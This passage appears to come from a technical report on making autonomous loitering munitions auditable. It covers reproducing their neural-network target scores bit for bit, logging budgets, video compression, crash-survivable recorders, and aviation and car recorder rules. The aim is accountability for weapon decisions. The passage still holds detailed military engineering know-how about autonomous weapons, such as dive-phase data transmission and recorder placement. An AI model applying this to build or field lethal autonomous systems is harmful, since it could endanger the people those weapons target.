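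A weapon maker should be able to keep the slowdown near the low end of the range, since it has one network and one chip and can choose the batch size itself. The slowdown still matters because, at 30 frames a second, the network has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If it normally takes 25, a 7% slowdown would bring it to just under 27, but a doubling to 50 would make it miss frames. Blank images also take time to process, so an unnecessarily large batch would waste time.

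Gond and colleagues propose a different method for servers. Their software generates tokens quickly with ordinary kernels, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size before showing them to the user. If a token differs, the software goes back to the last one that matched. More than half of the requests needed no correction. A munition can't undo a dive, but before committing to one it could recompute the decisive scores at a fixed batch size and act only on the recomputed values.

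Large models need several GPUs, and their outputs can change with the number of GPUs sharing each layer's calculations. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) deals with this problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number of GPUs, the batch size and the GPU version could all change a model's answers significantly, especially in models that reason at length before answering. Cankaya instead had each GPU compute whole layers and pass the results on, and the output was the same on one, two and four GPUs. A drone with two processors could therefore divide its network by layers without affecting the scores.

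### Chips, libraries and compilers

Tensor cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that multiply matrices, add several products in one step. On the A100, a data-centre GPU, they add eight products to a running total and cut off any digits that don't fit. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that these details vary between generations. The GPU's ordinary cores multiply and add exactly as the international standard for floating-point arithmetic specifies, so they give the same bits on every generation.

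Designers could use only the ordinary cores and fix the order of addition in software, so that later chips would produce the same sums. This could be much slower, because *Hawkeye* (2026) puts the speed advantage of tensor cores at ten times or more for some calculations on the A100 and its successor, the H100. Exponentials and square roots would also need attention, because Cankaya found that the GPU's special circuits for them deviate slightly from correct rounding.

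Results are much easier to reproduce on two copies of the same chip. Cankaya rented A100 GPUs from two companies and got identical results from both, as long as the software and other settings matched. An investigator should therefore be able to use any working computer of the same model, such as a spare from the depot, instead of the damaged one from the wreck.

Library updates are less predictable. Cankaya found no difference between versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for GPUs, on an A100. But the internal values of a language model changed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1. Nvidia had revised the list of available kernels between those versions. *Mojo* (2026) warns that an update can change the default kernel even when the developer's code stays the same. An army that updates its drivers should therefore rerun recorded flights and, if any result differs,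 treat the update as a new software version.

A compiler can alter results even when the source code and chip stay the same. For instance, it may merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds only once. Suppose a program calculates $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$ with three significant decimal digits. With separate operations, the product, 1.0201, rounds to 1.02, and the subtraction leaves 0. The merged operation subtracts before it rounds and gets 0.0001. To predict a GPU's output, Cankaya had to reproduce such mergers and a division that the compiler had turned into a multiplication. The investigator can avoid this work if the manufacturer has kept the compiled program and not just the source code.

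Such differences affect even simple statistics. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that, in a test of random number generation with fixed seeds, the mean and standard deviation still varied between systems. On GPUs, the standard deviation varied even between runs on the same system. Converting a network for a vehicle adds further differences. *Scalpel* (2025) tested AI frameworks for cars and traced inconsistent or invalid outputs to mismatched implementations, loss of precision and randomness. Repeatability tests should therefore use the converted network.

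If the right chip is no longer available, an investigator might imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and models every rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU. For one block of a language model, it predicted 71 million intermediate values with every bit correct. *Hawkeye* aims to do the same for tensor cores. Cankaya estimates that emulation takes at least ten times as much computation, which an accident investigator with a small network and several months could accept. But someone would first have to model the weapon's own chip and vision network and check the model against a working chip, which is much easier while the weapon is still in production.

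### Choosing a method for a weapon

Many AI frameworks have a deterministic mode, which replaces unordered additions with ordered ones or stops with an error if no ordered version exists. Testers should turn it on, if only to find out which operations have no ordered version. *Mojo* notes that some operations have no fast deterministic version, and a designer may prefer to replace these. Even in this mode, a replay can differ from the original run if the engine has been rebuilt, the batch size has changed or the chip is new.

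A fixed engine file avoids differences between builds without slowing the computation. For a weapon already in service, the most practical combination is probably one engine, one batch size, no atomic additions and a few spare flight computers. This setup can reproduce the original scores exactly for as long as the spare computers work.

Designers of a new weapon could use integer arithmetic. Whole numbers need no rounding, so the order of addition makes no difference unless a total becomes too large for its storage. That is easy to rule out. In a network with 8-bit weights and inputs, no product is larger than $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$. A 32-bit total can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, so it can't overflow with fewer than

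$$\frac{2^{31}}{2^{14}} = 131{,}072$$

products. A typical filter in a vision network, covering 3 by 3 positions in 512 channels, adds only 4,608.

Even when a network adds in integers, it has to scale each total back to 8 bits, and two chips may round differently if they do this in floating point. The conversion to final scores also uses exponentials, which chips may compute differently. Designers have to specify these steps exactly or carry them out in integers too. They also have to retest the network's accuracy, because 8-bit values are coarser. Buyers should ask whether an "integer model" also does its additions in integers. The models with varying output in Cankaya's tests had integer weights, but their kernels converted the weights back and did the additions in floating point.

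Whichever method the designers choose, the munition should log the network's outputs. Even if nobody can reproduce the network's arithmetic, the investigator can still use the logged outputs to replay the steps after it. If the network scores 10 vehicles in 20 categories, 30 times a second, with 4 bytes per score, the log grows by 24,000 bytes a second, or about 29 megabytes in a 20-minute flight.

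Cankaya suggests another check, which uses a hash of values from deep inside the network as a fingerprint of all the calculations before them. The munition could store one hash per frame, which takes less than 1 kilobyte a second. If the hash matches in the replay but the scores differ, the fault lies in the last few layers or in the score log. If the hash differs too, the investigator should check the frame itself, then the engine, the batch size and the chip. The hash can't show how large a difference is, so she needs the logged scores to judge whether rounding could plausibly explain it.

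## Fitting the record into limited storage and bandwidth

The random draws, probabilities and network scores of a 20-minute flight take up about 30 megabytes, and the camera frames used to compute those scores take up about a thousand times as much. Storage and radio capacity therefore largely determine whether an investigator can re-run the network or only the steps after it.

### A data budget for the munition

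Suppose the munition has one camera with 1280 by 720 pixels, stores one byte (8 bits) per pixel and takes 30 frames a second:

$$1280 \times 720 \times 1\ \text{byte} \times 30\ \text{per second} \approx 27.6\ \text{MB/s}$$

Over 1,200 seconds, that makes 33 gigabytes. The rest of the record is much smaller:

| Data | Rate | 20-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed frames | 27.6 MB/s | 33 GB |
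| A 40 MB checkpoint every 10 seconds | 4 MB/s | 4.8 GB |
| Video compressed to 4 Mbit/s | 0.5 MB/s | 600 MB |
| A 400-byte state record, 200 times a second | 80 KB/s | 96 MB |
| Network outputs | 24 KB/s | 29 MB |
| Random draws | 0.8 KB/s | 1 MB |
| *Capacity of a 50 kbit/s radio link* | *6.25 KB/s* | *7.5 MB* |

The state record summarizes position, speed, attitude, mode and the main tracks. Unlike a checkpoint, it doesn't contain enough to start a replay.

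A cheap memory card can hold 33 gigabytes, but it may not be able to write them fast enough. The fastest card listed in PX4's *Logging* wrote 2.9 megabytes a second on the autopilot's own hardware, about a tenth of the rate needed to record the frames. Most of the cards tested also paused several times a minute, for several hundred milliseconds each time. During a 0.3-second pause, the munition would have to hold 8.3 megabytes of frames in memory or lose some of them. The munition needs a faster drive and a buffer large enough to hold the frames during pauses.

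A slow processor can also cause data loss. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) reports a real drone flight in which 85.6% of log entries went missing after the researchers turned on two detailed logging options. The drone's processor was slow, and its software skips logging when it runs short of time. The log format can also be too slow. The munition produces 500 state records in 2.5 seconds, but Li's robot logger took 52 seconds to write that many one by one, because it checked the whole existing log before adding each record. A buyer should therefore ask how many entries the recorder loses under full load, as well as how much it can hold.

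In *AVS*, Wang, He and Shi (2025) avoid some of these problems by putting a self-driving car's recorder on a separate small computer, so that compressing and writing data can't slow down the driving software.

Measurements from real vehicles suggest that the munition's budget is realistic. PX4's default log grows by about 50 kilobytes a second, or 60 megabytes in 20 minutes. Choi and colleagues report that the log grows by 13.82 gigabytes a day with every message type turned on, which is 192 megabytes in 20 minutes. The munition's state record falls between these two sizes. None of these figures includes video.

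A self-driving car produces far more data. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Analysis of Storage Requirement for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured about 167 megabytes a second, or 200 gigabytes in 20 minutes, on a converted Lincoln with seven cameras and three lidars. The cameras ran at only five frames a second, and at 30 they alone would have produced over 480 megabytes a second. Wheel speeds, braking and the car's other internal messages came to just 0.2 megabytes a second. The sensors' data rates hardly changed between country roads, city streets and highways, so engineers can use the data sheets to estimate how much storage uncompressed recordings will need and expect to be within a few per cent.

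### Why a compressed video won't do for a replay

Ordinary video compression saves space by discarding detail that people barely notice. JPEG, the common format for still photographs, divides an image into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. A pixel with a brightness of 137 out of 255 may come back as 135. That change is nearly 1% of the scale, whereas rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes a number by less than one part in ten million. An investigator with the right engine file, batch size and chip still won't get the original scores if the munition's network processed uncompressed frames and hers processes the compressed video.

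Wang, He and Shi tested how compression affects CenterTrack, a program that detects and follows cars and pedestrians. JPEG files at quality 95 were about a quarter the size of lossless ones, and tracking accuracy rose slightly, from 0.894 to 0.895 for cars and from 0.651 to 0.653 for pedestrians. At quality 85, the files were about an eighth the size of lossless ones, and accuracy fell to 0.891 and 0.646. Such losses hardly matter for making maps, but any change in accuracy, up or down, is a problem for a replay because it shows that the program treated some frames differently. At the junction, the random rule stops applying if the gap between the trucks' scores grows by little more than 0.01.

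The simplest remedy is lossless compression, which returns every pixel unchanged. If it halves the size of the frames, the flight's recording takes up about 17 gigabytes. Images with noise or smoke compress badly, so designers should provide enough storage for the worst case. They also have to check that the encoder can keep up, since a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. In the AVS tests, saving an image took about 1.5 milliseconds as a JPEG, 35 as a WebP and 95 as a JPEG 2000 file.

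Another option is to save the image that the network received, which is usually a shrunken copy of the original frame. At 640 by 360 pixels, these images take up 8.3 gigabytes for the whole flight, and the investigator can use them to recompute the scores exactly. However, she can't check the shrinking step and may be unable to make out small objects. A compressed full-size video would help with both problems and take up only another 600 megabytes.

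Designers can also compress the video first and run the network on the decompressed result. The 600-megabyte file then contains the network's exact input, provided that the decoder always returns the same pixels, so the manifest should include the decoder. But 4 Mbit/s is 1/55 of the raw data rate. This is much stronger compression than in the JPEG tests, and the designers would have to retrain and retest the network on such images. At a fixed data rate, the video also loses more detail when the picture changes quickly, as it does in a dive. And if the encoder fails, the weapon loses its video input, which would give commanders a better reason to distrust the recorder than they had with Patriot.

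For the munition, saving the network's input seems the best compromise, because the weapon sees exactly what it would see without a recorder.

### Ring buffers, triggers and flight phases

A drone that patrols for ten hours would produce about a terabyte of raw frames. Crash-protected memory usually holds much less than an ordinary drive, so recorders that use it have to select what they keep.

Many recorders use a ring buffer, which might hold the last two minutes of frames (3.3 gigabytes) until a trigger event, when the recorder saves them. Wang, He and Shi note that crash recorders in cars keep around 20 seconds of data, sampled 10 times a second.

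This fails if the cause came before the window. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an attacker changes one control setting on a delivery drone. The drone flies normally for several days, until a sharp turn in strong wind makes it crash. PX4 deletes its oldest logs when space runs short, so on a busy drone the entry that explains the crash might have been deleted. Commands and setting changes take up a few kilobytes and belong in a separate log that the recorder never overwrites.

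The trigger can also come too late. A munition that waits until impact to save its buffer has almost no time to do it, so it should start saving when it selects a target.

Designers can instead vary the recording rate by flight phase, recording little on the way to the target area and everything once the munition arrives. Each period of full recording must begin with a checkpoint. The method also relies on the munition correctly identifying its flight phase. If an enemy feeds it false position signals, it may reach the wrong village while still recording at the low rate meant for the journey.

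A system that records in full only around decisions may miss the moments when the software could have broken off an attack and didn't, because programmers tend to count the attack as a decision but not these moments. The log would then leave out the reasons for continuing, which may be what the investigator most wants to know.

### Recording surprises

Choi and colleagues' RVPlayer records more when a vehicle behaves unexpectedly. They first fit a mathematical model of the vehicle's motion to data from normal trips. During operation, this model predicts what the vehicle should do next, and the logger compares the prediction with the measurements:

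$$f_{\text{next}} = f_{\max} \times \min\left(1,\ \max_i \frac{E_i}{E_i^{\max}}\right)$$

$E_i$ is the gap between the predicted and measured values of quantity $i$, such as height or roll angle. A drone has 12 such quantities. $E_i^{\max}$ is the largest gap that counts as normal, and $f_{\max}$ is the rate of the control loop, which was 400 times a second on the tested drones. If the largest gap is a tenth of its limit, the logger records 40 times a second. If any gap exceeds its limit, it records on every pass through the loop.

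RVPlayer records the disturbance at this variable rate. The disturbance is the part of the vehicle's acceleration that the motors don't explain, so it includes the effect of a gust of wind even without a wind sensor. RVPlayer also saves every command, along with positions, attitudes and sensor readings twice a second. To replay a flight, it runs the mission in a simulator, applies the recorded disturbances and regularly moves the simulated vehicle back to a recorded position so that errors don't build up.

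The method cut the delivery drone's log from 4.04 gigabytes a day to 0.17, and over all tests its overhead was 6.57% of a simple logger's. On a real drone, processor use rose from 55.2% to 57.1%. For every vehicle and mission, the average position error in replay was less than 0.73 metres and the average attitude error was less than 6.4 degrees. Without the recorded disturbances, the position error was more than four times as large. The replay is accurate enough to explain many crashes, but it is far from bit-exact, and it reproduces the vehicle's movement rather than its choice of target.

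A 20-minute flight logged at 0.17 gigabytes a day produces only 2.4 megabytes, which would fit through the munition's radio link. But the logger produces most of its data when something is going wrong. At its full rate it needs about 374 kbit/s, seven times what the link can carry, so the most useful entries might still be queued when the munition explodes.

The choice of what counts as a surprise is a bigger problem. When the munition dives on the flatbed, it flies normally and the motion model predicts its flight well, so RVPlayer would record at a low rate throughout the mistake. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness against an attacker who keeps each error too small to raise the rate. The regular entries would still show that something was wrong, but perhaps not when it began.

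Designers could instead have the system record more when its recognition results are surprising, such as when a vehicle's category changes or two sensors disagree. In the Tempe crash, this would have triggered extra recording early, because Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian within half a second of first classifying her.

### Objects that the software never detected

A change of category can trigger the recorder only if the software has detected something. Suppose a motorcyclist has stopped beside the flatbed and the network misses him. The munition would have broken off its attack if it had detected a person that close. The software produces no score, track or change of category for him, so he won't trigger a recorder that relies on it.

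Several recorders for cars can delete footage of events that their detectors missed. *The Smart Black Box* (Yao and Atkins, 2019) proposed keeping valuable data rather than simply the newest. *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021) describes a version in which event detectors give each frame a value between 0 and 1, which determines how strongly the recorder compresses it. When storage is full, the recorder discards the least valuable stretches first. This is sensible for collecting training data, but if the detectors miss a motorcyclist, they may rate the frames that show him as uneventful, and the recorder may delete them.

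Filters that don't recognize objects can fail in the same direction. AVS shrinks each image to 32 by 32 pixels, reduces it to a 64-bit fingerprint of its coarse patterns, and drops the frame if the fingerprint is almost the same as an earlier one. The mildest setting removed 28% of frames, which improved car tracking slightly but made pedestrian tracking somewhat worse. Wang, He and Shi explain that pedestrians are smaller, often partly hidden, and move less predictably. In the munition's video, each pixel of the shrunken image would be 40 original pixels wide, so a distant man could walk several steps without changing the fingerprint.

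A wrong event label can also make a recorder save too little. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi had wrongly labelled the event as a side collision and did not detect that she was underneath. A recorder that used that label to decide how long to record might have stopped too early. According to Cruise, a 45-second video shows the taxi pulling over. Clip length mattered again when Cruise played video for the California regulator, which complained that the dragging was left out, according to Luu's summary of the report to Cruise's directors.

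At least one trigger should therefore not depend on recognition. The munition can save its buffer when it arms the warhead or starts a dive, regardless of what the network has detected. It should also keep full frames at fixed intervals. One uncompressed frame a second would add 1.1 gigabytes to the flight's record and would show the motorcyclist if he was visible at all. On patrol drones, saving a few randomly chosen minutes from each flight would let testers estimate how often the network misses people, though it would rarely capture a particular accident.

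Wang, He and Shi leave open how to protect rare events from deletion and how to make the deletions auditable. A recorder should at least log which frames it dropped and why.

### What to keep when little fits

The following priority order puts small, irreplaceable data first. It assumes that the software processes 500 messages a second and that recording their sequence takes 8 bytes per message.

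| Priority | What to keep | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version manifest, mission order, commands, setting changes | Under 0.1 MB | Establish which software flew and what people told it to do |
| 2 | Random draws, probabilities and chosen actions | 2 MB | Check the choice rule |
| 3 | Message order and one hash per frame | 6 MB | Find where a replay goes wrong |
| 4 | Network outputs | 29 MB | Check the steps after the network |
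| 5 | State record | 96 MB | Play back the flight |
| 6 | Exact network inputs and checkpoints for the last minute | 0.7 GB | Re-run the network during the attack |
| 7 | Compressed video of the whole flight | 0.6 GB | Look for things that the software missed |
| 8 | Exact network inputs and checkpoints for the whole flight | 13 GB | Re-run everything |

The first five items add up to about 133 megabytes. A 1-gigabyte recorder also has room for the last minute of exact inputs, but that leaves only 170 megabytes for video, enough for the whole flight at about 1.1 Mbit/s. The picture will be poor, but poor video is better than none, because the exact inputs for the last minute can't show who was at the junction five minutes earlier.

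### What an expendable weapon can send home

Choi and colleagues exclude accidents in which nobody can reach the vehicle afterwards. A loitering munition is meant to explode, so investigators may have only the data it transmitted.

Some early drones also depended on their radio link for recording. The Predator had no onboard recorder, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and its ground station recorded all the imagery. Its line-of-sight link was rated at 4.5 Mbit/s, according to another document from the Federation, slightly more than the munition's compressed video needs. The ground recording was a good record of a Predator crew's decision because the crew worked from the same pictures, but a ground recording from an autonomous munition would contain only a degraded copy of the imagery its software processed.

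Larger aircraft have faster links. Aviation Week's *DRONE DOWNLINKS DENSE DATA* reports that a Global Hawk reconnaissance drone relayed imagery by satellite at 30 Mbit/s in an early test. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes later tests of a system meant to send hundreds of megabits a second from such aircraft. A link like that might carry the munition's raw frames, which need 221 Mbit/s, but a small weapon is unlikely to have room for the equipment. Even PX4's ordinary log needs about 400 kbit/s, eight times the link capacity assumed here.

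At 50 kbit/s, one 40-megabyte checkpoint would take almost two hours to send, so the transmitted data alone can't support a full replay. But during the quiet part of its flight, the munition can send the manifest's hash, each command it receives, all its random draws and one state record a second, which together take up less than 2 megabytes. It can also send hashes of the onboard log, which will help show tampering if somebody finds the recorder.

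The dive needs a stricter plan. Little public documentation describes what such weapons transmit before impact, so what follows is a suggested design. Suppose the dive lasts 10 seconds and the log may use 70% of the link, the limit that PX4 sets for streaming. The munition can then send 43,750 bytes:

| Order | What to send | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The decision record, three times | 3,900 |
| 2 | The exact image crops of both trucks, 96 by 96 pixels each | 18,432 |
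| 3 | One compressed picture of the whole scene | 16,000 |
| Every second | A state record | 4,000 |
| | Total | 42,332 |

The decision record is 1,300 bytes and contains the network's scores for up to 10 vehicles, a state record, the draw of 0.62, the chosen action and the time. The munition sends the record three times because buildings or jamming may block part of the signal as the munition descends. Sending one copy takes 0.3 seconds, so the software could send one before it commits to the dive.

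The crops are worth the space if the network scores each vehicle separately. An investigator can then run the two crops through a spare flight computer, at the original batch size, and check whether it returns 0.81 and 0.77. This repeats the most important calculation of the flight, bit for bit, from 18 kilobytes. But the crops contain only what the software detected, so she could find the motorcyclist only in the picture of the whole scene.

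The ground station should timestamp and store everything it receives, and record what it displayed to the operator. Fortune reports that Cruise's investigators reconstructed nearly every detail of the San Francisco accident but could not establish exactly what the remote staff had seen.

If the enemy jams the link or the commander orders radio silence, none of this reaches the ground. A second drone filming the strike from a safe distance may then provide the only recording. It could show the motorcyclist beside the flatbed, but not the scores or the random draw.

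## Bringing the record through a crash

The munition's radio link can't carry a full recording, so an investigator who wants to re-run the neural network needs memory that survived the impact. Airliners have carried such memory for decades, and the standards for it are a good starting point for drones meant to return, but they are less useful for a weapon that explodes.

### How a flight recorder survives

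A crash can smash most of a flight recorder without destroying the data, because only the crash-protected memory module has to survive. Curtiss-Wright's *Anatomy of a Flight Recorder* (2023) calls this module the most difficult part to make and qualify. A metal shell takes the impact, insulation slows the heat of a fire, and the memory chips sit in the middle. If the aircraft sinks, a locator beacon signals for 90 days.

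The tests come from EUROCAE's *ED-112A* (2013), a standard from a European body for civil aviation equipment. Two recorder makers list the levels, in ETEP's *D.T.MUX Sentinel ED-112* and Curtiss-Wright's *How do Flight Recorders Survive Aircraft Accidents?*:

| Test | Level | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3,400 g, 6.5 milliseconds | A sudden stop against the ground |
| Penetration | 227 kg dropped from 3 m, with the force on a 6.35 mm steel pin | Part of the airframe driven into the unit |
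| Crush | 22.25 kN for 5 minutes on each axis | Wreckage settling on the recorder |
| Shear and tension | 26.7 kN for 1 minute on each axis | Wreckage pulling the unit apart |
| Hot fire | 1,100 °C for 60 minutes | Burning fuel |
| Slow fire | 260 °C for 10 hours | Smouldering wreckage |
| Sea | Pressure at a depth of 6,096 m, and 30 days in sea water | Loss at sea and recovery weeks later |

The module also has to withstand immersion in fuel, oil and hydraulic fluid. Both companies sell recorders, but the figures are probably reliable because Acron Aviation's *SRVIVR25 brochure* gives nearly the same ones for a competing product.

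In the impact test, the deceleration rises and falls like half a sine wave. The total change of speed is

$$\Delta v = \frac{2}{\pi}\, a_{\max}\, T \approx 0.64 \times 33{,}400\ \text{m/s}^2 \times 0.0065\ \text{s} \approx 138\ \text{m/s}$$

This is like stopping from about 500 km/h within 45 centimetres. By the same kind of calculation, a munition that dives at 60 metres per second and whose warhead fails would experience a peak below 3,400 g if it took at least 8.5 centimetres to stop. Its nose could easily crumple that far. But none of the tests simulates a warhead exploding next to the recorder, so passing them is no evidence that the record would survive a successful attack.

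The slow fire can be harder to survive than the hot one. In a simple model of an insulated box, the temperature inside after time $t$ is

$$T_{\text{in}} = T_{\text{fire}} - (T_{\text{fire}} - T_{\text{start}})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ measures how slowly heat gets through. With a starting temperature of 20 °C and $\tau$ = 8 hours, the memory reaches about 147 °C after an hour at 1,100 °C, but about 191 °C after ten hours at 260 °C. Real modules may also contain a material that absorbs heat as it melts, which the model ignores. Still, investigators should get to a smouldering wreck quickly, even if the flames went out long ago.

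The insulation also traps heat that the chips give off, so designers keep as few electronics inside as possible. A replay record makes this harder because the exact inputs of the munition's network need 7 megabytes a second, compared with a few kilobytes a second for an airliner's flight data. Designers could put only the small, high-priority items, such as commands and random draws, in the protected module and leave the images on an ordinary drive.

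The last moments before a crash are the easiest to lose, because they may still be in temporary memory when the power fails. Curtiss-Wright's recorder can keep running through a power interruption of 200 milliseconds. If writing pauses for 0.3 seconds, 8.3 megabytes of full-size frames build up, and a drive would have to write more than 41 megabytes a second to save them within those 200 milliseconds. ED-112B, the successor to ED-112A, has a section on separate power supplies for recorders, according to GlobalSpec.

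### Mounting it in the tail or throwing it clear

Airliner crashes have shown that a fixed recorder is most likely to survive in the rear fuselage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, tells designers of large aeroplanes to mount it as far back as practicable, except where rear engines might crush it. The tail is also the obvious place in a munition with its warhead in the nose.

Deployable recorders separate from the aircraft in a crash so that they land clear of the wreckage, and many can float. EASA's conditions for them are mostly about preventing release at the wrong time. The design must prevent anyone from releasing the recorder by hand while the aeroplane can still move under its own power, the crew must get an alert if the recorder is no longer attached, and designers must consider the danger to people outside the aeroplane.

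A loitering munition could adapt this idea by dropping a small memory unit just before it dives. The unit would escape the explosion and could hold the exact network inputs and checkpoints up to the choice of target. It would not record the dive, including any late opportunity to break off, so the munition would still have to send that part by radio. The enemy might also find the unit first. This is only a suggestion, and a manufacturer would have to test whether the unit lands intact and whether anybody can find it.

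### Lighter recorders

A small drone can't simply carry a smaller version of an airliner's recorder, because the insulation doesn't shrink with the chips. Suppose the chips fit into a cube 2 centimetres wide and need 3 centimetres of insulation on every side. The module is then 8 centimetres wide, with 64 times the volume of the chips. Shrinking the chips to a 1-centimetre cube still leaves a module 7 centimetres wide. A full recorder commonly weighs several kilograms, and on a 12-kilogram munition it might displace the whole warhead.

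Cost is the other obstacle. Curtiss-Wright warns that a manufacturer will probably need several expensive rounds of tests, which makes little sense for a drone that costs less than the tests.

According to Appareo's *Understanding ED-155* (2021), EUROCAE wrote a second standard, ED-155, because smaller aircraft were coming under pressure to carry recorders and the industry wanted lighter ones. EUROCAE's *ED-155* (2009) requires a "robust" recording medium, while ED-112A requires a "crash survivable" one. A recorder that meets ED-155 has not necessarily been shown to survive the fires in the table above, so a buyer should ask for the test levels. ED-155 covers aircraft data, audio, images and data-link messages. A March 2025 revision, EUROCAE's *ED-155A* (2025), is mainly meant to keep weight and cost low. It also addresses electrically powered aircraft and the transmission of flight data,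 both of which matter for drones.

The less protection a recorder has, the more important it is to be able to read a damaged chip. EASA's *ETSO 2C197 A1*, an approval standard for recorders built to ED-155, requires the manufacturer to state that tools for this are readily available. It must also be ready to offer them to any safety investigation authority, even when no investigation is under way. An army could put the same requirement in its contract.

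For the cheapest drones, keeping copies of the record in ordinary memory in the nose and the tail may be the only affordable option. If each copy had an independent one-in-two chance of surviving a crash, at least one would survive in three-quarters of crashes. The real figure will be lower, because a fire that destroys one copy may well reach the other.

### ICAO's rules for remotely piloted aircraft

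The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, now has recorder rules for uncrewed aircraft in Part IV of its *Annex 6*. According to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, Part IV became effective in July 2024 and applies from 26 November 2026. Part IV covers certificated, remotely piloted aircraft on international operations. The treaty behind it excludes military aircraft, but an army could borrow its requirements.

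Countries put ICAO's standards into national rules. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft Part IV* (2025) sets the dividing line at a maximum take-off mass of 2,250 kg:

| | Over 2,250 kg | 2,250 kg or less |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder on the aircraft | Required on newly certificated aircraft | Recommended |
| Protection from crash and fire | Required with the recorder | In proportion to the risk of losing the data |
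| Copy at the pilot's station | Required as well | Can replace the onboard recording |

The Fijian text starts the recorder requirement three years after ICAO adopted Part IV but gives no date. standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations*, a bookseller's page, dates the adoption to 18 March 2024, so the requirement should start on 18 March 2027. It applies only to aircraft that first receive a certificate of airworthiness on or after that date. If the same weight limit applied to military drones, the US Air Force's Reaper (about 4,760 kg) would need a recorder, but the British Army's Watchkeeper (about 450 kg) would not.

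The onboard recorder must keep the whole flight or the last 25 hours, whichever is longer. The data include:

- everything sent and received over the control link, and any errors or interruptions in it
- flight path, speed, attitude and altitude, at least once a second
- the state of the flight controls, engines, power supply, navigation and flight modes
- warnings, such as a fire or a failure of the collision-avoidance system
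- images from any video stream that people use to manage the aircraft

On a plain reading, the last item doesn't cover a camera that feeds only the recognition software. The list also omits network outputs, random draws and checkpoints. An aircraft could therefore meet the requirement with a record good enough to reconstruct its flight path but not to re-run a decision about what the camera saw.

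Neither the US rules for drones under 25 kg (Part 107) nor the EU rules for the low-risk "open" category require a flight recorder. The US and EU do make many of these drones broadcast their identity and position, but an investigator can't tell from the broadcasts why a drone flew the path it did. For new models of crewed aeroplane, the FAA's *Investigative Technologies final report* recommends matching ICAO's requirements, which are based on ED-112A. It advises against ED-112B because ICAO has not adopted that version.

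### What the ground station can and can't supply

ICAO's rules for the pilot's station fill many of the gaps that hampered the Vincennes investigation. The station must record what its displays show, every switch the crew operates, and all audio, including telephone calls and conversations in the room. It should also record text messages. All recordings use the same time standard, so investigators can match a remark to what was on the screen. To respect the crew's privacy, the camera should leave out their heads and shoulders as far as practicable.

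The station must normally keep this data for at least 30 days after the flight, and longer after an accident. Thirty days may be too short for weapons. An army knows at once when it has lost a drone, but it may not hear for months that a strike killed a lorry driver. Armies should keep the station's records of every attack for much longer.

A ground recording is least useful when the link fails. If an operator orders the munition to break off and it strikes anyway, the station's log shows only that he sent the order, not whether it arrived. As with the Tornado's transponder, investigators need a record from each end, so the ICAO rules require larger aircraft to record the link too. If a lighter aircraft transmits its data instead of storing it, investigators may have no data from the moment the link fails.

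The rules also forbid encrypting either recording, because encryption may prevent investigators from recovering data from damaged memory. An army will find this hard to accept for a recorder that could fall into enemy hands.

Investigators also need to know that the recorder works. The rules require a yearly inspection that includes examining the data from a complete flight, though an authority can extend the interval to two years for reliable equipment. A loitering munition may spend years in storage and then fly once, so it has no earlier flight to examine. Its maintainers would have to run recorded test inputs through a sample of the stored munitions and check what the recorders save.

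### The YFQ-42A crash

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, injuring no one. The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed, semi-autonomous combat jet that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force to fly alongside crewed aircraft. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company traced the crash to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design for this aircraft (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The company changed the software, and the type returned to flight.

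This is the manufacturer's account of a fault in its own product, and Ryan's article gives no details of the data behind it. Readers can't tell whether the company re-ran the autopilot on the recorded flight, simulated the take-off or found the error by reading the code.

A re-run could easily fail if the recorder kept only sensor data, as in the Patriot example. An autopilot may read the aircraft's weight and balance from a file loaded before take-off, which belongs in the version manifest, or calculate them from the remaining fuel, in which case they belong in a checkpoint.

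Launching a weapon abruptly changes an aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that by December a YFQ-42A had launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay in a test. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kilograms. A recorder on such an aircraft should log when the missile left, when the software registered the launch, and which weight and centre of gravity the autopilot used before and after. If the software updated these values a second late, a log with only the final values would not show the error.

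### Event recorders and driving logs in cars

Cars carry two kinds of recorder that people often confuse. An event data recorder (EDR) records the car's motion for a few seconds around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs whether a person or the software was driving, and when control passed between them.

| Rule | What triggers an entry | What the recorder keeps |
|---|---|---|
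| UN Regulation 160 (EDR) | A speed change of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or a device such as an airbag firing | Speed, accelerator and brake use for 5 seconds before the crash, and the change of speed during it |
| US Part 563 (EDR) | A similar speed change, or an airbag firing | 5 seconds before the crash, extended to 20 seconds for future models by an amendment of December 2024 |
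| China's GB 39732-2020 (EDR) | A similar speed change, or an airbag firing | 5 seconds before the crash |
| UN Regulation 157 (DSSAD) | The software starts or stops driving, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a serious failure | The type of event, the reason, the date and the time |
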